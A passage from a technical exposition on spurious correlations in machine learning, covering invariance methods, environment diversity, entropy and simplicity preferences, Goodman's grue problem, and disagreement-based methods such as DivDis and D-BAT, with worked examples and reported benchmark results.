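For a combination of spurious features with weights $p$, $p^{\top}\mathcal{F}p$ is the sum, over all pairs of environments, of the squared change in the label's effect on that combination. Each eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is this sum for one direction, so a zero eigenvalue marks a direction in which no two environments differ. Zhou and colleagues prove that, apart from coincidental cancellations, the invariance condition identifies the intended features if all the eigenvalues are positive. Having all positive eigenvalues requires more environments than spurious features, in line with the count from Rosenfeld and colleagues. Fewer environments can suffice if the variation has a special structure.

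Suppose three environments have the vectors (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 2). The differences are (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which give

$$\mathcal{F} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. The zero belongs to the third feature, which follows the label more closely than the other two and never varies. Invariance cannot expose it.

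Zhou and colleagues also summarise the diversity of the environments with a single number, $\gamma$. In this model, $\gamma$ is the largest difference between any two environments in any one entry of the vectors. Here it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the third feature varied as much as the others. $\gamma$ measures how much the most variable feature differs between environments, but a tie depends on the least variable one. They acknowledge this limit, and their sample-size results add the assumption that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is at least proportional to $\gamma^2$.

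A fourth environment with the vector (0, 0, 1) would change the eigenvalues to 4, 4 and 1 and so break the tie. The zero eigenvalue would stay zero even with a thousand more environments if they all had 2 as their third entry.

The matrix can also show ties that a feature-by-feature check would miss. For the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1), each feature changes by 2, so $\gamma$ is 2, but the sum of the two features stays at 4. The matrix has eigenvalues 8 and 0, and the 0 corresponds to that sum.

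But $\mathcal{F}$ covers only the spurious features, and an engineer who knew which these were could delete them. A similar matrix for all the measured features would also have zero eigenvalues for the intended features. An engineer who expected three independent intended features and found four zero eigenvalues would have reason to suspect a tie, but couldn't tell from the matrix which direction was spurious.

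### Measuring stability feature by feature

Zhou and colleagues suggest a simpler check for practical use. For each feature $j$, calculate its correlation with the label in every environment, $\hat{\rho}_j^{(e)}$, and take the range:

$$v_j = \max_e \hat{\rho}_j^{(e)} - \min_e \hat{\rho}_j^{(e)}.$$

For the coloured digits with an additional mark in the corner, from the previous section, unlimited data would give these values.

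| Feature | Correlation in environment 1 | Correlation in environment 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Corner mark | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The mark's large range correctly makes it suspect. Colour has a range of zero, which makes it a candidate for a tie, but so does shape, and truly causal features also have small ranges. The check therefore produces a list of stable predictors, and a person has to judge which of them could stop tracking the label when the model is in use.

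The individual ranges are therefore more useful than their median, which Zhou and colleagues use to measure overall diversity. If the images had three corner marks like this one, the median of the five ranges would be 0.7. The environments would look diverse even though colour would be as tightly tied to the label as before.

A large range can also be misleading. Suppose the label equals a causal feature plus noise of variance 1. If the feature has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another, its correlation with the label is 0.71 in the first and 0.89 in the second, although the causal mechanism is the same. Zhou and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the intended features have the same distribution in every environment. But the range does detect the effect with the constant slope of 0.4, whose correlation with the label rises from 0.45 to 0.89.

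Pixels are not meaningful features, so for images Zhou and colleagues apply the check to the activations in the second-to-last layer of a network after ordinary training. The median range was 0.12 on a version of Colored MNIST with no variation in colour and 0.45 on one with a lot. The stage of measurement matters because the median also fell during training with invariant risk minimization, from 0.040 to 0.011, while accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 71% to 84%. A low value at that stage probably means the network has stopped representing colour, which is the desired result.

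### More variation or more data

An engineer with a limited budget may have to choose between collecting data from new sources and collecting more from existing ones. Zhou and colleagues compared these options on simulated data, usually with 20 features, 4 of them intended. They measured the share of the intended features that a method selected. Guessing would find 20% of them.

| Change | Intended features found before (%) | After (%) |
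|---|---|---|
| Diversity $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20 | 100 |
| Samples from 200 to 2,000 | 70 | 100 |
| Intended features from 8 to 3 | 73 | 100 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 75 | 93 |

At the lowest diversity, the method did no better than guessing. The gains of 80 points from more diversity and 30 from more samples are not directly comparable, because the experiments had different starting points and there is no known way to convert an increase in $\gamma$ into an equivalent number of extra samples. But they support collecting more varied data first when the available environments barely differ.

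On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the difference between the training environments in how often colour disagrees with the label. Accuracies rise well above 75%, so the labels in their version appear to be less noisy than in the original. All the figures below are for 2,000 training images.

| $\gamma$ | Method | Accuracy in the shifted environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary training | 82.0 |
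| 0 | Invariant risk minimization | 83.5 |
| 0.8 | Ordinary training | 92.0 |
| 0.8 | Invariant risk minimization | 94.5 |

Greater diversity raised the accuracy of invariant risk minimization by 11 points and that of ordinary training by 10, even though ordinary training does not compare environments. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the training data, because colour predicts the label less well in the pooled data when the relationship between them differs greatly across environments. The worst-group accuracies in the previous section follow the same pattern.

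The same paper reports gains on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and on Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. These gains are weaker evidence about the effect of variation, because the "high diversity" setting removed the shared spurious correlation instead of varying it, reducing its strength from 0.9 to zero.

More samples help once there is some variation to detect. At $\gamma = 0.4$, invariant risk minimization scored 72% in the shifted environment with 500 images, 10 points below a model trained on greyscale images. With 2,000 images, it scored 91% and the difference shrank to 2 points.

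### Failures that new variation would not fix

Poor results from an invariance method do not prove that two features are indistinguishable in the available environments, because a feature may satisfy the practical penalty but violate the real invariance condition. This happens in a counterexample from Kamath and colleagues, where training with the relaxed constraint did worse than ordinary training. Adding more environments of the same type does not fix the problem.

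The algebra is short. Let the label, shape and colour each be −1 or +1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time and colour disagrees a fraction $\beta$ of the time. The predictor gives a score of $a$ when shape and colour are both +1, and $b$ when shape is +1 and colour is −1. The scores change sign when both features do. With squared loss, the relaxed constraint in an environment is

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b.$$

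Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so scores that satisfy the equation for two values of $\beta$ satisfy it for all values. One solution, $a = b = 0.8$, ignores colour, but another, approximately $a = 0.96$ and $b = 0.29$, uses it. The second has the lower training loss when $\beta$ averages less than about 0.28 across the training environments, so the practical method selects it even with infinitely many such environments.

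An engineer can detect this fault by comparing the average label across environments for examples with the same score. At a score of 0.96, the average label is 0.946 when $\beta$ is 0.20 and 0.929 when $\beta$ is 0.25, so the predictor violates the full invariance condition. A predictor that relied on a tied feature would pass this comparison.

Large networks make the penalty weaker still. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore incurs almost no penalty, whatever features it uses. They propose applying a modified penalty to imaginary environments extrapolated from the real ones. This can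 magnify a small difference between environments, but there is no difference to magnify when colour is equally reliable in all of them.

Too few samples can also make features look tied. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 89% in the other, 1,000 red images from each give a difference of less than one standard error. It would take about 75,000 from each to make the difference as clear as the gap between 90% and 80% is with 1,000. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, the number of samples needed per environment grows in proportion to

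$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $k$ of the $d$ feature dimensions are intended and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving the diversity quadruples the requirement. Unlike a real tie, a near-tie of this sort yields to more data from the same sources.

Sampling noise can also cause the opposite error. Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of shape and colour in three environments by half a percentage point or less to imitate finite samples. The only predictor that then satisfied the strict form of the relaxed constraint gave every image a score of zero. An engineer therefore has to allow some tolerance in the test, but a wider tolerance lets in more near-ties.

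Finally, even when the data identify the right features, there may be no fast algorithm for finding them. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, even when the exact covariances in both are known. This means no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard even when the answer is guaranteed to be identifiable.

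Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different model, assuming that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. In simulations with many nearly invariant decoys, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. These are worst cases and deliberately difficult examples, which Zhou and colleagues do not claim resemble ordinary datasets. A practical sign of this kind of failure is that accuracy on fixed data keeps rising as the search becomes more thorough. If two features are tied, even a complete search would return both.

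### Features that nobody thought to vary

All the counts assume that the environments differ in *general position*, meaning without exact coincidences. Rosenfeld and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the exceptions have measure zero, so they would almost never occur if the environments' parameters were drawn at random from a continuous distribution. But a feature that stays constant in every environment is such an exception, and shared equipment or instructions can easily produce one.

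The number of spurious features, $d_s$, is also unknown in a real study, although the experimenter chooses it in a simulation. A real count would have to include everything that could mislead the predictor in later use, and a researcher can count only the possibilities that come to mind. The correlation check is similarly limited to features that somebody has measured or a network has learned to represent.

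The result that two environments can be enough has the same gap, because it applies only to a family of environments in which specified quantities change, such as the reliability of colour. Kamath and colleagues observe that adding one unrelated environment to the intended range of use can invalidate what the learner has found. If the engineers varied the ink but took every picture with the same camera, they cannot tell from their data how the predictor would behave with another camera.

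It helps to list what the environments have in common before counting them. For a group of hospitals, the list might include the software, the referral rules, the time of year and the company that trained the annotators. If any of these could change when the model is in use, the study needs at least one environment where it differs, even if there are already more hospitals than any theorem requires.

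## Choosing between equally stable features when no new environment can be had

Sometimes nobody can collect data from an environment that would separate two equally stable features. The records may be historical, or every hospital in the country may have the same isolation policy. The predictor will still have to produce a prediction for a patient who has a rash but is not on the isolation ward.

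Only something outside the data can decide that answer. No rule can be right about both the shape-first and the colour-first chain, but a rule can still be useful if most real problems resemble the chain it gets right. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which choose between equally stable features by favouring, for example, the one that carries less information or the simpler one.

### The information bottleneck

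*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) starts with a case in which shape and colour are each 0 or 1, and the label always equals shape, the intended feature. Colour agrees with shape more than half the time, but the rate differs between environments, so colour alone fails the invariance test. However, a predictor that uses shape can also give colour some weight without making any mistakes.

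For example, a predictor might give shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0.5, and answer 1 when the total is at least 0.75. This predictor is right on every training example. If someone later uses an ink that registers as −1, a digit with label 1 gets a total of 0.5, so the predictor is wrong. Even infinitely many environments of the original kind would not rule it out.

To remove the colour, Ahuja and colleagues use the *information bottleneck*, a principle by which a learner keeps what is relevant to the label and discards as much else as possible. They measure what a predictor keeps by its *entropy*, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record its output. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a constant has none. Their objective is

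$$\min_{w,\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} h^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le r^{\text{th}}, \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

Here $h^e$ is the entropy in environment $e$, and $r^{\text{th}}$ is the highest average risk the experimenter will accept. The last condition is the constraint from invariant risk minimization. Among the invariant predictors that are accurate enough, the method picks the one with the lowest entropy. If colour agrees with shape 90% of the time, shape has an entropy of 1 bit, while shape and colour together have 1.47 bits. Colour alone also has 1 bit, but predicting from it leads to errors.

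The proof that this works assumes that the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the intended one:

$$Z_{\text{spu}} = A Z_{\text{inv}} + W,$$

where $W$ is noise that averages zero and is independent of $Z_{\text{inv}}$. The output of a linear predictor that uses both features is then

$$\Phi_{\text{inv}} Z_{\text{inv}} + \Phi_{\text{spu}} Z_{\text{spu}} = (\Phi_{\text{inv}} + \Phi_{\text{spu}} A)\, Z_{\text{inv}} + \Phi_{\text{spu}} W.$$

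Deleting the last term causes no new errors, because the predictor already gave the right answer even when the noise pushed it towards the wrong one. It also lowers the entropy, since the sum of two independent varying quantities has a higher entropy than either alone. A predictor with the lowest entropy therefore cannot use the spurious feature.

The argument depends on which feature is noisier. If the intended feature were a noisy copy of the spurious one, the same algebra could remove the part found only in the intended feature.

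### Conditional entropy

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, aim directly at spurious invariant features. They add a penalty to the loss of invariant risk minimization:

$$\min_{h} \; L_{\text{IRM}}(h) + \beta\, H(f(X) \mid Y).$$

Part of the network $h$, written $f$, turns the input into an internal representation. The penalty $H(f(X) \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains in this representation once the label is known, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is low when examples with the same label have similar representations.

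Nguyen and colleagues assume that the network learns a mixture $Z = aZ_{\text{inv}} + bZ_{\text{sp}}$ of an intended and a spurious feature. The two are independent given the label, and given the label, both features and the mixture have a variance of 1, which implies that $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The crucial assumption is that the intended feature is less uncertain:

$$H(Z_{\text{inv}} \mid Y) < H(Z_{\text{sp}} \mid Y).$$

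A standard inequality for sums of independent variables gives

$$H(Z \mid Y) \ge H(Z_{\text{inv}} \mid Y) + b^2\big(H(Z_{\text{sp}} \mid Y) - H(Z_{\text{inv}} \mid Y)\big).$$

The assumption makes the bracket positive, so any weight on the spurious feature raises the entropy, and the minimum is at $b = 0$. If the spurious feature is the less uncertain one, the same proof with the two features swapped shows that the minimum is at $a = 0$, so the method keeps only the spurious feature.

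Nguyen and colleagues note that if the two features have the same total entropy, their assumption means the intended feature carries more information about the label. This is often false of tied features. In the main coloured-digit example, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and shape 75%, so the entropy given the label is 0.47 bits for colour and 0.81 bits for shape. Minimizing conditional entropy therefore favours colour, just as ordinary training does.

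The assumption is harder to interpret for continuous features. The intended and spurious features have the same variance, and the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance. For the intended feature to be "less uncertain", its distribution must therefore be further from normal than the spurious feature's. There is no obvious reason why this should be true of a cow's outline compared with the colour of a field. The practical version also departs from the theory, because part of its penalty uses an implementation from Ahuja and colleagues that replaces entropy with variance, which the theory holds fixed.

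### Results on two coloured-digit datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on two versions of Colored MNIST. In the original, noisy-label version, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. The clean-label version adapts a dataset from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020). It has ten classes, and the label is always the true digit. Each digit has its own colour. In one training environment, every image has its digit's colour. In the other, 10% of the images get a random colour instead, and in the test environment every image gets a random colour.

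| Method | Test accuracy, clean labels (%) | Test accuracy, noisy labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.3 | 17.2 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.5 | 16.5 |
| Information bottleneck, ordinary training | 71.8 | 17.7 |
| Information bottleneck, invariant risk minimization | 71.8 | 18.4 |
| Conditional entropy, invariant risk minimization | 85.7 | 17.5 |

The entropy assumption explains the difference between the clean-label and noisy-label results better than Nguyen and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the success on clean labels to colour and shape being independent given the label. They are also independent given the label in the noisy-label version, where colour depends only on the final label. The next table gives the entropies in the pooled training data, counting only the part of shape that is relevant to the label.

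| Dataset | Entropy of shape given the label (bits) | Entropy of colour given the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0 | 0.41 |
| Noisy labels | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The assumption holds for clean labels and is reversed for noisy ones. The reversal only partly explains the accuracies near 17%, which also depend on tuning the settings on the training environments. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on data from the test environment, invariant risk minimization reached 67.0% on the noisy-label version without the bottleneck and 67.7% with it. Ordinary training with the bottleneck reached 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

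Colour is less stable than shape in both datasets. With noisy labels, as in the original experiment, its reliability differs between the training environments. With clean labels, an image's colour identifies its digit 100% of the time in one environment and about 91% in the other. Given enough data, an exact invariance test would reject colour alone as a predictor in either dataset.

The test rejects shape and colour together on the dataset with noisy labels but accepts them on the one with clean labels, because there shape determines the label and colour adds nothing. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues prove that ordinary training and invariant risk minimization approach the same solution when labels are clean. The rise from 61.5% to 85.7% is thus good evidence that an entropy penalty can remove a redundant colour feature. Neither dataset tests a choice between two features that are each stable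 on their own.

### When the intended feature varies more

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, construct an example in which the intended feature and a spurious one both predict the label perfectly in two environments. The intended feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and its sign gives the label. The spurious feature has the same sign, but takes only the values −1 and 1 in one environment and −0.5 and 0.5 in the other. The bottleneck selects the spurious feature because its entropy is 1 bit, compared with 2.58 bits for the intended one. If the spurious feature's sign is reversed in a new environment, the predictor is wrong every time.

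They prove that the information bottleneck fails in this way, with or without the invariance constraint, whenever the spurious features linearly separate the two labels across all the training environments and have less entropy than the intended features in each one. Separation is likely when there are many spurious features and few environments, as with photographs. The entropy condition is also plausible, since a cow's outline changes with its breed, posture and the camera angle, while most pastures are green.

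Their experiments include datasets with either ordering of the entropies. The table shows the error rates with three training environments.

| Dataset | Feature with less entropy | Ordinary training, error (%) | With bottleneck, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and backgrounds | Intended | 45 | 22 |
| Intended feature is a noisy copy of the spurious one | Spurious | 40 | 50 |
| Spurious feature is an effect of the label | Spurious | 18 | 50 |

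The bottleneck halved the error when its assumption held and raised it in the other two cases. The results with invariant risk minimization were mostly similar, except that the bottleneck lowered the error from 50% to 33% on the noisy-copy dataset. In Deng and Jia's own remedy, a person labels altered examples, which adds new information instead of relying on a preference.

### Simplicity

On the last of these datasets, ordinary training did fairly well because the intended feature leaves a wider gap between the two classes, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours features with wide gaps. Training therefore introduces a preference between features even when none is explicitly specified. The best-known preference of this kind is *simplicity bias*, which *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes as a tendency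 to favour simple hypotheses even when more complex and possibly more robust ones fit the data equally well.

One explanation is that most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, so training is more likely to find one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews this idea and evidence that a stronger preference for simplicity can improve performance on image tasks.

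Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of features in terms of description length. A hypothesis's total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. Suppose a colour rule takes 50 bits and is right 90% of the time, while a shape rule takes 500 bits and is always right. Correcting the colour rule's errors takes 0.47 bits per label, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description after about 960 labels. In the paper's semi-synthetic experiments, networks learned features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

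More data helps in this example only because shape predicts better than colour. In an exact tie, neither rule needs any corrections, and the shorter rule wins however many labels there are. Marty and colleagues also identify cases in which the unreliable feature is the more complex one. Limiting the data can then make a predictor more robust, because there is too little data to justify describing that feature.

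In 2020, Shah and colleagues tested which feature networks use when two features predict the label equally well. Each image combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not affect their predictions. They still relied on the digit when the researchers tried larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and combining several networks. The digit was the simpler feature, but it would be the wrong one for a classifier meant to recognize vehicles.

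*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result. It reports that networks trained on this task do generally attend to the photographs, if one treats a network's highest-ranked components as its most important features. A network may therefore have learned the complex feature even when its answers don't depend on it.

Which feature counts as simple can also depend on details that are irrelevant to the task. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with the input

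$$x = (\beta_c\, y, \ \beta_s\, a),$$

where $y$ is the label, $a$ is a spurious attribute that equals $y$ with probability $\alpha$, and both are −1 or +1. The numbers $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ set how strongly the intended and spurious features appear in the input. Training favours the spurious feature if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended one to be selected. When the two features are equally stable, $\alpha$ is 1 and the stronger one is selected. Changing the contrast of the images could reverse the outcome.

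*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found a similar reversal with handwritten digits and one spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did better than Muon, a newer optimizer with less simplicity bias, because the digit was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on it and did worse than Muon, which learned both features at once.

Preferring the simpler feature is reliable only if the intended feature is simpler in the form the network receives. The hope that language models represent truth more simply than human opinion relies on this preference, as do some proposed penalties against models that predict their evaluator's verdict.

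### Goodman's argument

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then, so all of those emeralds are also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Examining more green emeralds before then would support both equally.

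Green and grue are thus exactly tied. Goodman's construction works for any set of available environments, since we can always define a feature that equals shape in those environments and colour everywhere else. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor for non-linear data that is close to a working example. It uses the intended features near the training data and all the features elsewhere. New environments can break a tie between shape and colour, but they always leave artificial ties like this one. Even a successful use of invariance therefore relies on a preference, usually unstated, for ordinary features over artificial ones.

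Goodman rejected the objection that "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a date. He argued that this depends on the language one starts with. The word "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for this speaker the definition of "green" mentions a date.

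Description lengths also depend on the language used. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program for any rule by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can exceed the difference in length between two tied rules. Entropy penalties can also depend on how the data are presented. Deng and Jia repeated their experiments after mixing the inputs with a random rotation, which loses no information. On the animals and backgrounds data, the error of ordinary training with the bottleneck rose from 22% to 41%.

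Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green", and other words for the same things, in many past predictions, but have hardly ever used "grue". When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman recommends the one with the better entrenched predicates. Past success alone is not enough to choose between "green" and "grue", because anyone who had predicted grue emeralds would so far have been right just as often.

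Entrenchment gives an engineer a reason to prefer a cow's outline to its background, since people have long identified animals by their shape. However, the fact that people have long relied on a feature does not show that predictions based on it will be right. The record of use also comes from particular environments. For example, if every hospital has always put measles patients in an isolation ward, staff may have a long and successful record of inferring measles from the ward.

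Frank Jackson offered a different solution in "Grue" (1975), arguing that no special class of predicates is necessary. Suppose every lobster someone has seen was red and had been cooked. This is no reason to expect uncooked lobsters to be red, because the observed lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. Similarly, the emeralds examined so far would still have been green if nobody had examined them before the date, and so would not have been grue. Their being grue is therefore no evidence that emeralds first examined later are grue.

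Applying Jackson's condition is close to asking what an intervention would do. A doctor can apply it to the rash and the isolation ward, but only with knowledge that is not in the records. Someone who believed that all emeralds were grue would also disagree about what colour an unexamined emerald would have been.

### What a user has to defend

Before relying on a preference, a user needs a reason to think it favours the intended feature in their problem. Accuracy on the available data cannot provide that reason, as the coloured digits example showed.

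Knowing how the labels were produced can give a reason to choose one stable feature over another. Ahuja and colleagues argue that in most human-labelled datasets the object alone determines the label, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background. They add that annotators may use the background if the object is blurred. A user who relies on this argument should be able to show that the annotators could see the objects clearly.

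Even then, the argument does not settle an exact tie between features. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background determines the label just as the intended feature does. An entropy penalty then favours whichever feature varies less among animals of the same kind, which may well be the background. The user would also have to argue that the intended feature varies less, as measured by the quantity the software actually minimizes.

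Success on benchmarks is weak support, because the people who build a benchmark decide which of its features is noisier. Past cases in which features were equally stable are better evidence, if later data showed which feature was reliable. For example, a hospital group might have records of earlier predictors that it moved to new sites.

The more harm a wrong choice would do, the stronger the evidence has to be. On digits with reversed colours, a predictor that follows shape is 75% accurate and one that follows colour is 10% accurate. To expect 70% accuracy, a user would have to be at least 92% sure that the preference selects shape. The deployed predictor would still score either 75% or 10%.

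## Building rival predictors and labelling the cases where they disagree

Labelling a few well-chosen examples can decide between predictors that fit the training data equally well. If one predictor recognizes cows by their outline and another by the grass, a single labelled picture of a cow on sand shows which to keep. The training data contain no such picture, but an engineer often has many unlabelled pictures from the place where the predictor will be used. The engineer can train several predictors that all fit the labelled data but differ on the unlabelled data. A person then labels a few of the examples on which they differ, called the *disagreement set*, and the engineer keeps the predictor that gets them right.

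The approach goes back to two papers from February 2022. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn) introduced DivDis, and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues) introduced D-BAT.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee and colleagues mention a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and then it does badly on the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. DivDis is meant to find both the drain classifier and the lung classifier. It works as follows:

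1. Build a network with a shared body and several output layers, called *heads*, each of which makes its own prediction.
2. Train every head to predict the labels of the labelled data.
3. At the same time, run the network on unlabelled examples from the intended setting, and penalize heads whose predictions there depend on one another.
4. Rank the unlabelled examples by how far apart the heads' predictions are, and have a person label the top few.
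5. Keep the head that is most accurate on those labels.

Steps 2 and 3 minimize

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $f_i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the usual loss on the labelled data. The second is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The third keeps the distribution of each head's predictions close to an expected distribution $p(y)$, which prevents a head from reducing the mutual information to zero by predicting the same label for every example.

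Lee and colleagues penalize dependence between heads instead of rewarding disagreement, because a head that always predicts the opposite of another head uses the same feature.

They removed every training example that broke the correlation between the label and a spurious feature, so that the correlation was perfect. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst group, which is the combination of label and spurious feature where its accuracy is lowest. Group DRO is an older method that gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss.

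| Label | Spurious feature | Ordinary training (%) | Group DRO (%) | DivDis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

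DivDis did best on five of the six tasks. The comparison is uneven, because the other two methods did not use the unlabelled data, and Lee and colleagues expected them to fail. In a fairer test that gave rival methods extra labels, DivDis with four labels from the intended setting did better than two methods that trained on 128.

The diversity penalty is essential. When Lee and colleagues trained two bird classifiers independently and used labels to pick the better one, its worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, because both had learned to rely on the background.

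Sometimes a person can choose between the predictors without a new label. For the pictures that pair a handwritten digit with a car or truck, a heat map of one training example showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the classifier should recognize vehicles can choose the second head.

### Agree to Disagree

D-BAT trains separate networks one after another. The engineer trains a model $h_1$ in the ordinary way, which usually learns the simplest feature, and then trains a rival $h_2$ to minimize

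$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}(h_2(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{\tilde x} -\log\Big(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\Big).$$

The first sum covers the labelled examples and the second covers the unlabelled examples $\tilde x$. $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that $h_1$ assigns to label 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The bracket is therefore the probability that the two models would disagree if each independently sampled a label from its own predicted probabilities. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rival must disagree.

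Suppose that colour and shape both equal the label in every training image, and that $h_1$ follows colour. On an unlabelled image with colour 1 and shape 0, $h_1$ predicts 1 with certainty, and the penalty becomes $-\log p_2^{(0)}$. This is 4.6 for a rival that also follows colour with 99% confidence, and 0.01 for one that follows shape with the same confidence. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that when the two features are perfectly tied in training, as here, and the unlabelled data contain only the combinations missing from training, the best rival follows shape alone.

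They tested D-BAT on images in which the spurious feature matched the label perfectly during training. In the test images, that feature was random.

| Training images | Unlabelled images | Ordinary training (%) | D-BAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–9, each with its own colour | Same digits, random colours | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Digits 0–4, each with its own colour | Digits 5–9, random colours | 27.1 | 90.1 |
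| Digit paired with a coat or dress | Same items, random pairs | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| Digit paired with a coat or dress | Digits with other fashion items | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digit paired with a car or truck | Same items, random pairs | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| Digit paired with a car or truck | Digits with other photographs, such as frogs | 50.0 | 58.0 |

The unlabelled data don't have to match the intended setting exactly, although the result for vehicles fell sharply when those data contained no vehicles. These scores also depend on labels, because Pagliardini and colleagues picked the better of the two models by its accuracy on labelled images in which the spurious feature was random.

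### How often rivals should disagree

The two papers disagree over how to measure diversity, and each is right about a different kind of unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information the wrong measure, because two predictors that always give opposite answers have the highest possible mutual information. For example, suppose one predictor follows colour, another follows shape, and both features are evenly split between 0 and 1. If the two features always take opposite values, the predictors never agree, yet their mutual information is at its maximum.

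| Colour and shape agree in unlabelled data (%) | Predictors disagree (%) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 25 | 75 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |

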